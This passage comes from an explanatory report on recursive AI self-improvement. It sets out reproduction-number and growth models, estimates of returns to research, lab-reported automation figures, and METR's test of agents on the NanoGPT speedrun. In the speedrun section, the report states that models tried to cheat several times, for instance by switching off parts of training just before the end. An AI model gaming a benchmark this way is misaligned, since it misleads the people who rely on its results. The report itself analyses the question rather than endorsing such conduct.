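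Three quantities determine what a small improvement leads to. The first, a, is how much it could raise the productivity of further research. The second, χ, is the share of that potential which survives the development pipeline, and the third, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as x rises. Burtsev combines them in a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

Suppose a 1% improvement could make researchers 0.8% more productive, but half of that gain is lost, and the next improvement is 0.3% harder to find. Then R = 0.5 × 0.8/0.3, or about 1.3. Each improvement eventually leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, just as each neutron in a supercritical pile leads to more than one further neutron.

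The share χ depends on more than how far AI has replaced people. It can be high in a laboratory where people still review everything, if they work quickly and the good ideas reach the next model, and low in a fully automated laboratory where most of the AI's ideas fail their tests or never make it into a new system. χ may also fall as AI produces more, if reviewers or the computers used for experiments can't keep up. Doubling the number of ideas an AI generates therefore raises R very little if the extra ideas are left waiting for review or testing.

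R plays the same part as the return to research in the growth model, and without a delay the two are equal. If x = ln A and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, dividing Jones's equation by A gives

dx/dt = δC^λ × e^(−βx) × e^(λx).

The factor e^(−βx) makes research harder as A rises, so σ = β. The factor e^(λx) is the contribution of the growing number of AI researchers, so χa = λ. Therefore R = λ/β. If AI does only part of the research, χa becomes λ × e, where this e is the percentage rise in research effort for a 1% rise in A. R is then (λ/β) × e. The same product determines whether progress accelerates in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev reached his threshold independently and acknowledges the resemblance.

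The match depends on assuming that the resources needed for research tasks fall at the same rate as the computation needed for training, and that a, χ and σ stay constant. Burtsev lets all three vary, so an AI can move above and below the threshold as it develops.

R does not depend on the speed of research or on how long gains take to feed back into it. Hiring more people or buying more chips may double the pace of progress, but in the basic model it doesn't change R, just as adding neutrons to a pile from outside doesn't change k. The threshold is R = 1 whether the delay is a week or ten years. The delay affects only how fast change happens above or below that threshold.

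Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which makes them a small example of Yudkowsky's global case.

Gains probably also take longer to pass between laboratories than to feed back within one. If a laboratory's own gains feed back into its work in three months and the other's take a year to reach it, the same calculation as for software and chips gives a doubling time of about 3.2 years. If both took three months, it would be 1.8 years. Gains that arrive through a competitor can therefore lengthen the doubling time as delayed neutrons do, even if they are entirely software.

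### How the delay limits speed

To find out how fast the feedback acts, Burtsev considers two copies of the same laboratory, one of which gets slightly ahead through a lucky idea. If R is above 1, its lead grows over time. If R is below 1, the lead shrinks, because the leader is already working on harder problems and its better AI doesn't fully make up for the added difficulty.

Let v be the speed at which x is rising, τ the delay before an improvement speeds up research, and s the rate at which the lead grows. Burtsev's equation for s can then be written as

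s/(vσ) + 1 = R × e^(−sτ).

The product vσ is the rate at which progress is making research harder. If progress is so fast that vσ is very large, the first term almost disappears, which leaves e^(sτ) = R, or

s = ln(R)/τ.

Faster research can bring the growth of the lead closer to this limit but never past it. When research takes almost no time, the delay accounts for nearly all of each round, so the limit corresponds to a doubling time of τ × ln 2/ln R, the same as for a simple chain reaction with generation time τ.

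Burtsev's main examples use a delay of half a year, which he considers plausible but did not measure. The table shows how long a small lead would take to double with that delay.

| R | vσ = 1 per year | vσ = 10 per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.7 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 months |

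In Jones's equation with β = 0.5, a vσ of 1 per year means that efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, and a vσ of 10 means that it doubles every 13 days. The limit therefore matters only when progress is already extremely fast. At sevenfold a year, the research itself takes up much of the time, and a lead grows far more slowly than the delay alone would allow.

The limit applies to small leads, not to AI capability as a whole. With R = 2 and a half-year delay, efficiency can double in much less than six months if there are enough researchers and chips. Since x is logarithmic, a lead that doubles every six months grows from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. The approximation behind the formula becomes unreliable once the lead is no longer small.

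Under the formula, halving the delay raises the limit as much as squaring R does. If R is only slightly above 1, squaring it is a modest change. A laboratory with an R of 1.1 would gain as much from raising R to 1.21 as from cutting its delay from six months to three. But a laboratory with an R of 3 would have to raise it to 9 to get the same gain as from halving its delay.

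## What past AI progress says about the return to research

Burtsev's R equals the return to research, λ/β, when AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. AI has never done that, but economists can estimate λ/β from years in which people did the research, using only how fast the technology improved and how fast the research effort grew. Estimates for AI range from well below 1 to well above it.

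### Estimating the return from two growth rates

When efficiency grows at a steady rate in Jones's equation, L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_L that of research effort, then λ × g_L = β × g_A, so

λ/β = g_A/g_L.

Both are continuous growth rates, so something that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. The method gives only the ratio, not λ and β separately, so it cannot show how sharply progress would accelerate.

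Cunningham and colleagues note that the formula is exact only in steady growth. It can be badly wrong when research effort has recently sped up, because results take time to follow. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for a true return of 1.2, and research effort grows by 20% a year for a long time and then starts tripling every year. After three years of tripling, the formula would give a return of only 0.7, and it would pass 1 only after about five. AI companies have expanded very quickly in the past few years, so estimates based on recent data could be too low.

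### Falling productivity in other industries

The best-known study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), covers research in general rather than AI. It compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and found in every case that effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. Its main example is the computer chip, where research effort rose eighteenfold, a figure Thorstad also cites. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in productivity at about 6.8% a year.

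Even so, the chip industry's return was about 5, so β was only about a fifth of λ. Eth and Davidson cite similar results for computing hardware in general. In an earlier report, Davidson found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had historically halved the cost of computing power about seven times. For graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high. Davidson counted cumulative rather than annual research, but in steady growth the two rise at the same rate, so his results are comparable with the chip figure above.

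### Image recognition and other software

Software is harder to measure. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the methods for fitting Jones's equation to data and warn that the results can be "highly uncertain or unreliable". All three worked at Epoch AI, which produced the estimates for five kinds of software that Eth and Davidson collect.

| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
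|---|---|
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a standard logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to today's leading AI systems. Epoch found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. The estimated return ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, which doesn't account for uncertainty about whether headcount was the right measure. If the average researcher became less able as the field grew, effort rose more slowly than headcount and the true return was higher than estimated.

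The estimated return depends just as much on how progress is measured. OpenAI also studied image recognition and found that the computation needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. If research effort grew at the same pace in both studies, replacing Epoch's nine-month halving time with OpenAI's 16 months would lower the return from 1.4 to about 0.8.

Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. In a study covering several decades, the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large amounts of data. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year over a similar period, which suggests a return of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this estimate. Close to half of the classes hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms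 could have put the median, and therefore the return, near zero.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the return to research in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. Ho and Whitfill think the measures of both effort and progress are too poor to settle the question.

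### What the figures for language models imply

Cunningham and colleagues have collected the published data on language models, the most likely basis for an AI that does research. In their rough calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. The calculation below uses the separate figures they list for staff and chips, but the results are this report's.

Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, say 2.5-fold. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To combine them, one needs to know how much each contributes to research. A company that spends its money well will keep moving it between staff and chips until the last dollar buys as much research either way. In that case, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more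 of that input. One study in the list found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With weights of one third for staff and two thirds for chips, research effort grows at a rate of

1/3 × ln 2.5 + 2/3 × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10,

which means that it triples every year.

The efficiency figures come from four studies. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) and Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked at pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho alone (2026) estimated progress across the whole development process. The table divides each growth rate by 1.10.

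| Study | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho | whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Whether the return is above or below the threshold therefore depends on which efficiency figure is used. The weights on staff and chips matter much less, because the two have grown at similar rates. If efficiency triples every year, the return is 0.9 counting only chips and 1.2 counting only staff.

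A third input, the chips companies use to run AI systems that help with research, could matter more, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and the return in the middle row would fall from 1.0 to 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calculation, partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024, before AI coding agents were widely used.

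### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

Even the threefold figure is uncertain. According to Eth and Davidson, the underlying study found that efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The return would be 1.5 if the doubling time were 5 months and 0.5 if it were 14.

Developers also improve models after pretraining by training them further, finding better ways to prompt them and connecting them to tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much on particular tasks as training with more than five times the computation, and occasionally as much as training with a hundred times. Estimates for the whole process should therefore be higher than those for pretraining alone.

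That does not explain why one estimate for the whole process is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that figures for the computation used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, and an error in those figures causes an error in the efficiency estimate. Progress may also have sped up by the time of Ho's 2026 estimate. If it did, growth has not been steady, and dividing one growth rate by the other does not give the exact return.

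The cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, which is also a roughly tenfold improvement a year. But this figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a compromise halving time of six months for both training and running, or a fourfold improvement a year. With the same growth in research effort as in the table, the return would be about 1.3.

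Part of the improvement may have come from spending on data rather than from discovering better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the gain came from filtering pretraining text and from expensive new data for later training. Spending on data would then be a research input too, and there are hardly any figures for it. If that spending grew faster than spending on staff and chips, the returns in the table are too high.

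The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues differ for another reason. Most studies assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation whether the model is large or small. Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings had been greater for large models. This means efficiency has no single growth rate, and part of the gain that seems to come from better ideas comes from applying them on more chips.

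### Would the return be the same on fixed chips?

All these estimates come from a period of rapidly growing computing power. The computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An AI that improved itself through software alone would not have that growth, and its return to research could be lower for two reasons.

First, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch counted only researchers in its study of image recognition, so it attributed to them some progress that came from having more chips. In the calculation for language models, staff have a weight of only a third. If automation doubled the number of researchers while the chips for experiments stayed the same, research effort would rise by only 26%, and the effective return would be a third of the value in the table. Even the tenfold estimate would then give a return of only 0.7.

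Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double and the full return applies. Their argument holds if small experiments can show how to improve large models. As support, they mention that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding a new method that works at that scale.

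The second reason is that some algorithms may pay off only with more computation. Cunningham and colleagues show how misleading past progress could be in the most extreme case. Let T be the computation used for training and C the capability that results. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so researchers calculate efficiency as C/T. Suppose that the truth is instead

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If the algorithms are already good enough for much larger models, A is greater than T and C equals T². Anyone who then calculates C/T gets T. With computation growing fourfold a year, efficiency would also seem to grow fourfold a year, although nobody had discovered anything. If the supply of chips stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop at once.

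Gundlach and colleagues found nothing so extreme, since small models also improved. But progress was only 1.5-fold a year at that scale, which the leading developers had left behind. Eth and Davidson raise the same concern, suggesting that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have no new scale to move to, and improvements might get harder to find much faster than in the past.

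Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for ways to make better use of a fixed number. An AI with no prospect of more chips would look for ways to do more with the chips it had, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

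One figure in the same paper fits this explanation. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model that is tiny by current standards. At 1.5-fold a year, the total would have been 17-fold. Progress may have been faster because people have worked on such models for their own sake, for instance in a public effort to train a small model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. This is weak evidence about small models in general, since it comes from a single model that many people have tried to speed up, but it suggests that progress on a fixed amount of computation can be quick when someone aims for it.

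### From past returns to a forecast

Eth and Davidson use this record to estimate the return when AI does all the research. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and from preliminary work at Epoch that suggested a return at least as high for language models. They then raise this estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining and for methods that let a model think faster, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that measures of efficiency leave out. Their resulting range is about 1 to 4.

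Holding hardware constant lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, with the lower values applying if progress requires large experiments. All three adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the return across the threshold. The two upward adjustments also can't be applied to every estimate. Ho's tenfold figure already covers the whole development process, so raising its return of 2.1 to allow for work after pretraining would count the same gains twice.

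Forethought cites a separate estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden, which also allows for progress beyond efficiency. They expect 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes seven and a half years at a return of 1.2, under four years at 3.6, and nearly six centuries at 0.4.

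## How strongly current AI feeds back into AI research

Those returns would apply in full only if AI did all the research. AI currently does part of the research, so the strength of the feedback also depends on how much a better AI adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from published figures. They concluded that the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

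### A threshold of 15%

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single score. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

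return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln A.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. For the last number they use 6.5, because ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grows by a factor of e, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores by the same 4.5 points.

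With a return of 1, efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which means each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Anthropic, for example, would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point actually raises productivity, they compare two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%.

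At that rate, a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by 0.56%, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. In the growth model, feedback of this strength still makes efficiency eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help.

### How easily the result could change

In a note for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table keeps the 6.5 and the 16 points and shows how the strength of the loop changes with other published inputs, against a threshold of 1.

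| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Return of 0.4 | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 0.23 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times (METR survey, high end) | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times (METR survey, low end) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 4 times, but only for the third of research that staff contribute | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The only combination that passes the threshold requires the engineers' estimate to hold for all of research and the return to be as high as the most optimistic figure for language models. With a fourfold gain, the return would have to exceed about 1.8.

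Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They also point out that research speeds up less than the engineers do, since it needs more than labour. The last row of the table shows how much this could matter. The engineers were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The 9% is an average, though, and the latest points may add more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points had made research only 15% more productive and the next eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each later point would have added about 17%, just enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

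The paper also suggests a way to estimate the feedback from spending. Older data imply that one more ECI point is worth as much to a developer as running about 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If running AI systems takes up 5% of research spending, a point adds at most 1.5% to research effort, a tenth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Even if a point is worth 30% more copies, running AI would have to take up about half of research spending to close that gap. No company publishes this share, and the 15% to 30% range comes from two separate studies of older models. By this method, though, the loop could strengthen quickly even if models improved no faster than before, because developers spent more of their budgets on running them.

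The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it is based on the assumption that better algorithms help models of every size equally, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they had not. If a doubling of efficiency on a fixed number of chips were worth only half as many points, each point would have to add about 31% to research effort instead of 15%.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several self-reported figures that suggest much stronger feedback. Most come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In September Anthropic added an "R&D Automation Index", which Mint describes in *AI's role in building AI surging?* That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

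| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Lines added to Anthropic's main codebase that Claude wrote | over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Amount of code | Lines added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff poll | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI at all | median of 4 times among 130 research staff in March 2026 |
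| Training-code test | How much faster Claude makes code that trains a small model | about 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Automated research intern | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, done under human direction | reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |

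The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of the research consisted of writing code. If coding took up a third of an engineer's time and AI did all of it instantly, the engineer would get 1.5 times as much done. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and expects that the true effect in March was somewhat smaller than the fourfold gain its staff reported.

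Some of the extra work would also never have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

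Faster coding also shifts delays to other steps. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer helps. Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The R&D Automation Index covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put over 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. It examined internal records such as Slack messages and says it used its own models to rate them.

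Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up AI development. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure speed. If Claude took over 26% of the staff's work and needed none of their time, they could finish the rest about 1.35 times as fast. The tasks on which Claude only collaborates would add to this, but the index doesn't show by how much. The share can also jump when a slightly better model moves many tasks from AL3 to AL4.

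In OpenAI's claim, people still choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. An AI that needs help to finish a task lasting days saves its supervisor less time than the length of the task suggests.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what to do next without showing them how the work had turned out. Another Claude, which could see the outcome, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement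 is improving, but it isn't generally better than a researcher's.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. In Burtsev's terms, such an improvement adds little to the reproduction number because most of it is lost before reaching the next model.

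### Why agents find the easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how AI agents can make real discoveries without speeding up research for long. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If a developer spends x_P on people and x_A on agents, and r_P and r_A say how quickly each finds improvements, the share left to find is

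h × e^(−r_P x_P − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_P x_P).

Suppose that agents can reach half of the improvements and search ten times as cheaply as people, with r_A = 1 and r_P = 0.1 for each $10,000. For $20,000, agents find 43% of all improvements and people find 18%. For $70,000, both find about half. For $200,000, people find 86%, but agents still find only half because they can't reach the others. The cheapest plan is to spend the first $22,000 or so on agents and the rest on people.

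In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, after which people go back to finding improvements at the same proportional rate as before. In most growth models, by contrast, a better AI permanently speeds up research, because these models represent all past progress as a single number, so easy and hard gains of the same size count equally.

The loop could still sustain itself if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. Cunningham and Shetty state this condition using time horizons, the length of tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Each doubling of the time horizon would have to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it would depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just too hard for current agents to find, and nobody knows that number.

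They guess that in March 2026, agents working alone could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week or, in another passage, in about a month. Running the same agent twice would not double the gain. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by around 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, which included adjusted settings and even changes to the random seed, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

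Easy gains can also be very large if nobody has looked for them yet. In one benchmark, an AI made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with a standard mathematical library. This helps explain Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic says the result depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparison with people more informative. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast.

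The model leaves out some important ways AI contributes. People use AI to speed up their own work, and a human discovery can make new improvements possible for an agent. Agents have also made useful gains in real systems that experts had already worked on. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini training by 23% and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Improvements like these feed back into AI development, even if each can be made only once.

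### A test on well-optimised code

METR tested what agents can still add after people have found most of the easy gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps.

METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but calls this figure very uncertain. It interviewed two of the most active participants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Most of the participants' time went into ideas that didn't work.

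METR then gave AI models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no speedup beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. AI is better value than people only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort in the project so far.

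The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but that most only adjusted settings. He singled out one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The models also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

People had found much deeper improvements. Cunningham and Shetty mention Muon, a new way of updating a model during training. It cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two earlier contributions from AI systems had brought gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%.

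This is the best direct evidence that agents working alone add little to algorithms that people have already optimised. But the test covers only one small model, and METR didn't include the strongest systems available by autumn 2026. The Decoder expects newer models such as Opus 5 to do better because they waste less effort on dead ends. The test also leaves out people working with AI. Most research now happens this way, and Anthropic's staff were describing this kind of work when they reported a fourfold gain. A strong feedback loop could therefore exist even if agents alone were still poor researchers.

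### How far is the loop from the threshold?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calibration. Much of this gap could come from the assumption about how much of the research the fourfold gain applies to. If it applies only to the third that staff contribute, the calibration gives 0.19, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself.

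Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each increase in its ability speeds up research less than the one before. In September 2026 he also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. But he called for better data and warned that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that returns are diminishing, but find that progress has accelerated. They also estimate that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

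Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is consistent with Naam, who also says that AI is already helping to improve itself. Even a loop with a strength of 0.2 speeds up progress, but growth would slow down without people and new chips.

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues warned that the feedback could become strong enough to compress years of progress into months. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. As evidence of rapid automation, they cite Anthropic's 26% figure and OpenAI's reports of AI doing tasks that would take its staff days. They write that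 some experts expect full automation of AI research within a few years.

The paper is mainly concerned with what would happen once AI research is fully automated. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research, according to 董's Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If such returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

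Returns of this size would not be enough by themselves to make progress ten times as fast within a year and a half. Suppose efficiency triples every year at the start and λ is 0.6. In Jones's equation, progress then becomes ten times as fast only after about eight years if the return is 1.2, and after just under three years if it is 1.9. To reach that speed sooner, within the year and a half, AI would also have to cause a large initial jump in research effort, perhaps by adding millions of new researchers.

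So it matters how much a million copies can do together. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that models of an intelligence explosion assume far too much. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents solves many problems faster, but the benefit falls steeply as problems get harder. He concedes that the data are limited and that future systems may work together better.

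How much this matters depends on the kinds of problems in AI research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Large numbers of agents could do much of that work even if none of them had a great idea. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has recently advanced very quickly by working persistently on easy problems that people had overlooked. If AI research has enough such problems, the loop could grow strong without any breakthrough. In the speedrun, though, people had already searched for two years, and agents then found little of value.

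The calibration and the September paper are compatible because they concern different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues ask what follows once AI does all of it, when a return of 1.2 would be enough for acceleration if copies stayed equally useful. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They signed the paper as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

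### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. By November, Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the company had acknowledged that its pace could now be twice that of 2024 and 2025. He concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. The definition Anthropic gave in June was stricter, requiring an AI that could design and develop its successor on its own.

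METR also reported on AI research from inside Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes the report's main findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". METR used Anthropic's private capability index and other unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the result.

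The report led several forecasters, including Paul Christiano, to expect very advanced AI sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There’s No Time* with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting. He thought the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress.

These findings weaken Naam's argument that progress had not accelerated, but they don't show that the loop has passed the threshold. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the growth model, a loop with a strength of only 0.4 would eventually produce the same speedup. So would a loop above the threshold that had only recently started to speed up research.

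## What could weaken or end the process: bottlenecks and ceilings

An AI that had passed the threshold for self-sustaining improvement could fall below it again. Self-improvement needs inputs that better algorithms do not supply, and a shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback until progress slowed. Even with enough of every input, the AI might run out of possible improvements.

### Inputs that better algorithms do not supply

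The most disputed of these inputs is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, and the other 90% on training that did not directly shape a released model. The chips that run the AI researchers could also run short. So could chips for final training runs, which are needed because some algorithms help only in large models.

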